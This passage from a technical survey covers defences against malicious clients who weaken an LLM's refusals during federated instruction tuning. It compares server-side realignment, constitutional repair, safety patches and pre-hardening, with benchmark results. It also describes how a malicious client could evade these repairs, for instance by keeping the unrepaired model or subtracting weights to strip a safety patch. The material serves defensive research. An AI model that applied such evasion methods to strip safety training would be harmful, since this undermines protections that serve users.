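Clients could send their shadow adapters openly and hide only the main updates. But each shadow adapter is trained on the same private data, so it could reveal some of that data to the server.

Not every federation uses secure aggregation. Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and Gestin (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, argue that existing protocols are impractical for large, unreliable networks because they require heavy coordination between clients and assume that messages arrive on time. Secure aggregation would be easier for a few well-connected hospitals to use than for millions of phones, and hospitals also have strong reasons to want it.

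Servers can use cryptography to check updates that no single server can read. Li, Cai and colleagues review several schemes in which two or three servers jointly compute how similar the updates are. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per update, so it might fit into such a scheme with modest overhead. The clients would have to trust the servers not to pool the data they hold.

A single server could also apply a probe to the averaged update. In the invented calculation with ten clients, three of them malicious, this average still lies ten standard deviations from an honest one along the harmful direction. The server could therefore detect that a round contained harmful updates and skip it, but could not identify who sent them. None of these studies tested this. But if three of ten clients were malicious and the server drew three per round, it would skip 71 percent of rounds and discard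 most of the honest clients' work.

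## Realigning the combined model on the server

In realignment, the server briefly trains the combined model on refusal data, usually mixed with ordinary instructions and answers. The server can do this without knowing which clients sent harmful updates. Realignment requires only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, and it doesn't depend on an honest majority. The procedure is the same whether malicious clients, unwitting clients or safety-neutral data weakened the model's refusals.

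Ye and colleagues proposed realignment in the paper that introduced the attack. They recommend it as the final step before releasing any model trained by federated instruction tuning.

### Three sources of repair data

After the last round, Ye and colleagues train the averaged LoRA adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. At their usual batch size of 16, the model would see each example eight times. Some examples are refusal data, and the rest are safety-neutral data that should keep the model helpful. They tested three sources for these examples:

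1. The server samples them from an existing dataset.
2. An outside chat model writes them. In these experiments it was Mistral-7B-Instruct.
3. The combined model writes its own.

For the second and third sources, the server prompts the model to write ten questions that a malicious user might ask to get dangerous information, and repeats this until it has enough questions. It then prompts the model with each question, adding a warning that the question is dangerous and a request for a safe response. The training example contains the question and the safe response but not the warning, so the combined model learns to respond safely without it. For the safety-neutral examples, the server prompts the model to write practical everyday questions and records its normal answers.

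An attacked model can write its own repair data, even though it complies with most harmful requests, because the warning makes it more likely to respond safely. Training on these responses then makes safe behavior its default. This fits the finding by Cao and colleagues that models still encode which requests are harmful after fine-tuning has weakened their refusals.

Ye and colleagues produced the generated attack data in nearly the same way, telling the model to answer without considering the consequences. The attack and repair data draw on the same generated questions, which could make the repair look more effective than it is. However, the BeaverTails attack used other questions, and repair with the outside model worked at least as well against it.

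### How much refusal returned

The table gives MD-Judge scores with three malicious clients in ten, followed by first-turn MT-Bench scores in brackets. The column headings list the honest data first, then the harmful data.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no repair | 66.15 (4.19) | 66.15 (4.19) | 43.27 (4.75) | 43.27 (4.75) |
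| Attacked, no repair | 25.96 (4.14) | 11.35 (4.19) | 12.31 (4.54) | 5.78 (4.40) |
| Repaired with an existing dataset | 44.23 (4.11) | 34.32 (4.19) | 17.50 (4.85) | 13.27 (4.61) |
| Repaired with an outside model's data | 84.23 (4.23) | 83.08 (4.18) | 82.12 (4.33) | 72.50 (4.13) |
| Repaired with its own data | 72.88 (3.73) | 72.69 (3.89) | 57.69 (4.39) | 62.12 (4.33) |

The outside model's data raised the MD-Judge score by 58 to 72 points. Robust aggregation rules raised it by at most 5.4 points in the same four federations. The repair also worked in a federation of 100 clients, where the MD-Judge score rose from 9.42 to 82.12. When half of the honest data was programming exercises, the score rose from 7.50 to 87.88, and the model solved about as many problems on a standard programming test as it had without an attack. With Mistral-7B as the trained model, the Rule score rose from 45.77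 to 89.04, within a point of its value without an attack.

Repair with the model's own data was somewhat less effective and caused a larger loss of helpfulness in the LMSYS-Chat federations, where the MT-Bench score fell by 0.41 and 0.30. The model was learning from its own everyday answers, which were probably worse than those of a finished chat model.

Ye and colleagues also varied the length of this repair from 100 to 500 steps. Every length improved safety in all four federations, and 400 steps gave the best MT-Bench score in each. With WildChat and BeaverTails, the MD-Judge score was at least 41.73 at every length, close to the 43.27 that the federation scored without an attack. A shorter repair can therefore recover much of the lost safety.

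The existing dataset helped much less, especially with WildChat. In the federation with WildChat and BeaverTails, 97 more of the 520 answers contained a refusal phrase after the repair, but MD-Judge rated only 27 more as safe. The model may have learned to apologise and then help anyway. The same dataset also failed to improve an unattacked WildChat federation, where the MD-Judge score fell from 43.27 to 41.35. This suggests that the quality of the examples limited the repair.

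Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, also found that the choice of dataset matters. They removed the safety training from chat models on a single machine, then tried to restore it with two public preference datasets. One worked clearly better, which they attribute to its being larger and covering more kinds of harm.

### Why a repaired model can be safer than one nobody attacked

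When repaired with the outside model's data, the model scored higher on MD-Judge than the federation without attackers in all four cases, so the repair must have done more than reverse the attack. The federated model had learned refusal only from chat logs, while Mistral-7B-Instruct was already trained as an assistant and received an explicit warning with each dangerous question. Training on Mistral's responses transferred some of its refusal behaviour to the federated model.

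For a fairer comparison, the federation without attackers should receive the same repair. Ye and colleagues did this with WildChat, and the table compares the MD-Judge scores.

| Federation | Before repair | Outside model's data | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 43.27 | 74.62 | 69.62 |
| Attack with BeaverTails | 12.31 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| Attack with generated data | 5.78 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

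After repair with the outside model's data, the attacked models scored about as well as the model that had never been attacked. After repair with the models' own data, the attacked models stayed 7 to 12 points behind, so some of the damage remained.

The Rule scores were less impressive. After repair with the outside model's data, they exceeded those of the unrepaired federation without attackers in only one of the four cases. In the LMSYS-Chat federation with BeaverTails, for example, the repaired model scored 77.31, compared with 82.88 without an attack. The wording of the new refusals may explain this. Ye and colleagues' example of a safe response begins by stating that hacking into someone's phone is illegal, and phrase matching would count such an answer as unsafe if it contained no stock apology. The reward model, which doesn't depend on fixed phrases, and MD-Judge both gave the repaired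 models higher scores in all four cases.

Realigning a model that doesn't need it can make it worse. In the WildChat federation without attackers, the outside model's data lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.75 to 4.24. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a more worrying effect in Gemma-2-9B, a chat model that resisted most of their attempts to make it unsafe. Realigning it with LoRA and two other methods made it give unsafe answers more often.

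### What the clients' own safety data contributes

The AdvBench results partly support the idea that 1,000 examples on the server can restore refusal after almost any attack, which might make the clients' own refusal data unnecessary. When Ye and colleagues varied the number of malicious clients from one to four in ten, the Rule score after repair stayed between 74 and 82, with no clear trend. Using a robust aggregation rule before the repair also made little difference. The MD-Judge scores after repair ranged from 82.31 with Krum to 88.08 with FoolsGold, compared with 84.23 with plain averaging.

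The clients' data still matters for helpfulness. When Ye and colleagues trained the base model only on the outside model's data, without federation, it was safer but less helpful than a model trained on one client's data. When they used the same data to repair a federated model, safety improved without a loss of helpfulness.

A server without an outside model depends more on the clients. After repair with their own data, the attacked models scored about 73 when the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat and about 60 when they held WildChat, so what the models had learned from the clients limited how well this repair worked.

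Clients may also hold examples that the server would not generate. For instance, a bank's logs might show how customers ask about moving stolen money, while a general model's list of dangerous questions might cover only hacking and bombs. Testing on AdvBench would not reveal this gap because its requests are blunt.

Al Mamun and colleagues note that work on federated safety usually assumes the clients do the safety training. They warn that training on safety data alone at the server could make the model forget what it learned from the clients, whose data the server doesn't have. But a federation that relies on clients to train refusals also lets them influence what the model refuses. The paper's main attack uses this influence to bias a model through refusal training.

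### Alignment clients in the final rounds

Li and colleagues tested a repair within the federation on the three chat models that had stayed unsafe after the malicious clients left. Only three "alignment clients" participated in the last four rounds, whose data were AI-generated conversations in which an assistant responds safely.

Realignment reduced the attack success rate, which had been as high as 65 percent, to below 10 percent. It took about as many rounds as the attack had.

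The models also lost some accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3 percent on medical questions, the task the honest clients had trained it for, and 20 percent on mathematics, which no client had trained it on. Li and colleagues conclude that realignment may be a poor choice when performance on the intended task is critical.

Li and colleagues' procedure probably made the loss larger than necessary. Their alignment clients trained only on safety conversations, while Ye and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples to protect helpfulness. The learning rate was also much higher than in Ye and colleagues' federation, so four rounds could change a model considerably. A server could mix mathematics and public medical questions into the repair data, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

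The experiment also requires clients that the server can trust. If one of the three alignment clients were malicious, it would have a third of the weight in rounds with no ordinary clients to dilute its influence. The server could avoid this by doing the alignment training itself.

### Repairing the model every round

Repairing the model only at the end leaves clients with unsafe models during training. This does little harm if they use those models only for training, but a company that has joined a months-long federation may want to use the improving model before training ends.

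Noh and Baek repair the model after every round, before the server sends it out again. They use constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. In their version, one of the principles is to avoid harmful responses. The training data comes from a conversation with three turns:

1. The model gives a harmful answer to a provocative question.
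2. A second prompt asks it to criticise that answer.
3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the answer in line with the principles.

The server first trains the combined model to give the rewritten answer directly. It then applies DPO, with the rewritten answer as preferred and the original harmful answer as rejected.

The table shows the results under FedAvg when every client's data contains harmful examples. In the HHH test, the model picks the safer of two answers, so guessing would score about 50.

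| Model | AdvBench, Rule score | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before federated training | 99.6 | 60.0 | 6.8 |
| Federated, no protection | 72.5 | 49.3 | 2.7 |
| With constitutional training | 96.2 | 57.3 | 5.8 |
| With constitutional training and on-device filter | 96.3 | 63.7 | 6.1 |

Constitutional training recovered most of the lost safety and helpfulness. The filter added almost nothing on AdvBench but improved the HHH score. Noh and Baek got similar results with SCAFFOLD, an alternative to FedAvg that corrects for differences between clients' data.

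Surprisingly, safety training more than doubled the MT-Bench score. The clients' data had damaged the model's writing in general, and the rewritten answers may have taught it to write fuller replies again. If so, some of the AdvBench gain may also come from better writing. Training the server's model on ordinary chat data for the same number of steps would help separate the two effects, but Noh and Baek don't report this test.

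Frequent repair works partly by stopping the damage from building up. Suppose the clients move the model one unit away from refusal each round, and the server's training then removes half of the total shift. Within a few rounds, the shift settles at two units before each repair and one unit after. Without repair, it would reach 50 units after 50 rounds.

In this method, the server runs 50 training steps per round, twice as many as each client. These repair steps took 3.2 minutes per round on four data-centre graphics cards, compared with 80 minutes for a full pass through the repair data. Over 50 rounds, the repair took about 160 minutes and the federated training took 140, so the repair more than doubled the total time. A full pass every round would have taken nearly three days.

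Noh and Baek's server also had unusually suitable repair data. The repair data and the clients' data both came from SQuARe, a collection of sensitive questions, although the examples were different. A real server has no access to its clients' data, so such a close match would be hard to find.

Repeated harmful training and realignment may also gradually degrade a model. Zhang, Li and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five cycles of both. After each realignment, the model was somewhat less safe than after the previous one, and its general ability declined modestly. Each cycle did far more damage than one federated round would, so the effect may be weaker in a federation. They also found that DPO was usually the best realignment method, but not when the harmful training had used LoRA, as it does in most federations.

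### Refusing too much

None of these federated realignment experiments reports how often the repaired model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model could keep its MT-Bench score and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Multiple-choice medical questions are also unlikely to reveal these refusals.

A model with a near-perfect safety score can still refuse too many safe prompts. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned chat model that refused 100 percent of harmful prompts but also refused 15.6 percent of safe ones, up from 2.8 percent. Although the fine-tuning was not a safety repair, the result shows why researchers need to measure refusals of harmful and safe prompts separately.

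The ordinary examples that Ye and colleagues mix into the repair data should limit excessive refusal, because they teach the model to keep answering everyday questions. They are less likely to help with borderline questions, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose or a security engineer's about how a virus spreads. A better mix would include such questions with helpful answers. Excessive refusal isn't inevitable, since training on replacement refusals in the earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues didn't raise the refusal rate on XSTest above the original model's.

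### Whether short repairs work on unfamiliar requests

Ye and colleagues realigned their models with blunt questions about dangerous information and then tested them on AdvBench, which contains many similar requests, so the high scores might not carry over to subtler requests or jailbreaks. Experiments on single machines give some idea of how far a short realignment can generalise.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single example can be enough to realign a model. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten passes on one question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. Attack success on a separate set of harmful requests fell from 95.5 to 0 percent in a Llama 3 model and from 98.8 to 10.0 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 12.1 percent before the harmful fine-tuning. They also realigned GPT-4.1 after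 fine-tuning it on database queries, reducing attack success from 12.4 percent to 0. They used ten examples for this because OpenAI's service required at least that many.

Their explanation is that gradients from safety examples lie mostly along a few directions, which point almost opposite to the gradients from harmful examples. Training on one refusal would then move the model back along much the same path that harmful training took, even for unrelated requests.

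This repair was much less reliable in a later test. In *TRACE* (unrelated to the detector of the same name), Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied it to two models damaged with three harmful datasets, then tested the models on requests from StrongREJECT, which they had not used for the repair. The table gives the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged safe.

| Harmful data | Llama-3.1-8B, before repair | After repair | Qwen3.5-9B, before repair | After repair |
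|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowAlignment, 100 examples | 18 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| PureBad, 500 examples | 10 | 67 | 5 | 53 |
| SafeRLHF, 1,000 examples | 11 | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The repair worked perfectly in one case and had almost no effect in two others. This contradicts Zhang, He and colleagues' claim that the method works regardless of how many harmful examples a model has learned from. Li, He and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, and updated all of each model's weights, which probably damaged the models more than training an adapter would have. Even so, a repair that succeeds on one model and dataset may fail on another.

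Ye and colleagues' repair is much larger, with 1,000 examples and 500 steps, so it is less likely to fail for lack of training. But its AdvBench scores don't show how it would perform on StrongREJECT or against jailbreaks. An operator should test the repaired model on requests from a different source than the repair data.

### Whether the repair survives further training

A client might fine-tune the finished model on its own data, or the federation might start another series of rounds. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) lists such further training as one weakness of repairing a model after fine-tuning, because the provider may not know whether it will happen.

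*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives the most relevant evidence, though its experiments ran on a single machine. The researchers further trained two chat models on harmful requests paired with refusals, which reduced attack success to 0 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. The table shows attack success in percent after this fine-tuning, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Extra refusal examples | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights |
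|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 2.4 | 44.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 10,000 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 4.5 | 9.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 10,000 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 67.5 |

The model's refusals could weaken in the second stage even when attack success was 0 percent beforehand. When the researchers updated all the weights, training on just 100 harmless examples raised attack success to between 60 and 86 percent. LoRA training did less damage, but the damage grew with the amount of data. With 5,000 examples, three of the four models with extra refusal training were less safe than the same model without it.

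These models were safety-trained without first being damaged, so they aren't exact equivalents of a repaired federated model. But a client that trains a repaired model on its own ordinary data would be doing much the same as the researchers did in the second stage.

Repairing the model takes few safety examples. In the same study, ten brought attack success back to 0 percent after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning mostly stayed stable, although one model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Starting the model's answer with words such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another, without any training. This supports the idea that fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse, and helps explain why training on a few safety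 examples can work.

The server can repeat the repair whenever it trains the shared model further. It cannot control the copies that clients fine-tune privately, so each client would need to test and repair its own copy. A malicious client can avoid the repair by keeping the model it received in the last round before the repair.

### Preparing the protection in advance

Some newer methods avoid retraining each damaged model. Li, He and colleagues train a single LoRA adapter in advance as a safety patch. They simulate harmful fine-tuning on a copy of the original model and, after each step, train the patch to restore refusals and preserve ordinary abilities. The patch therefore learns to work on models with different amounts of damage. If $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is a fine-tuned model and $\phi$ is the finished patch, the repaired model is simply

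$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{ft}} + \phi.$$

The patch raised the share of safe answers to at least 94 percent in all the researchers' main tests, including those in which the one-example repair failed. Task accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. Older methods that add or remove parts of a model's weights sacrificed more accuracy to improve safety. Strengthening one such method raised a harmfully trained model's share of safe answers from 10.5 to 74.4 percent, but lowered a harmlessly trained model's accuracy on a summarising task from 50.4 to 6.3 percent.

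A federation could apply the patch to its combined model in moments, but Li, He and colleagues assume that users can only send requests to the finished model and never receive its weights or the patch. In a federation, clients have the weights. If the server added the patch after the last round, a client that also had the unpatched model could subtract its weights from the patched model's to recover the patch, and then remove it from later versions.

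*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another repair that needs no training. The method finds the direction associated with refusal in the original chat model's internal states and writes it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This would suit a federation that started from a chat model better than one that started from a base model, which has little refusal behaviour to copy.

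Before the federation begins, a developer can also try to make refusals harder to remove. In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) train a model so that small changes to its weights do little to help it learn harmful answers. They then reduce the influence of suspected harmful examples during fine-tuning. In a federation, the second step would have to run on the clients' devices, where a malicious client could switch it off. The first step would not depend on the clients, but Nguyen, Le and colleagues warn that protection fixed in advance may fail after many training steps or at high learning rates, both of which can occur in federated training.

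Akram and colleagues tested two earlier methods of protecting a model before fine-tuning, and a combination of the two, on Llama-2-7B. After harmful fine-tuning, the best version refused only five of the ten test requests. With so few requests and only one run of each version, this is a rough estimate, but it gives little reason to think that protecting a model in advance could replace repairing it afterwards.
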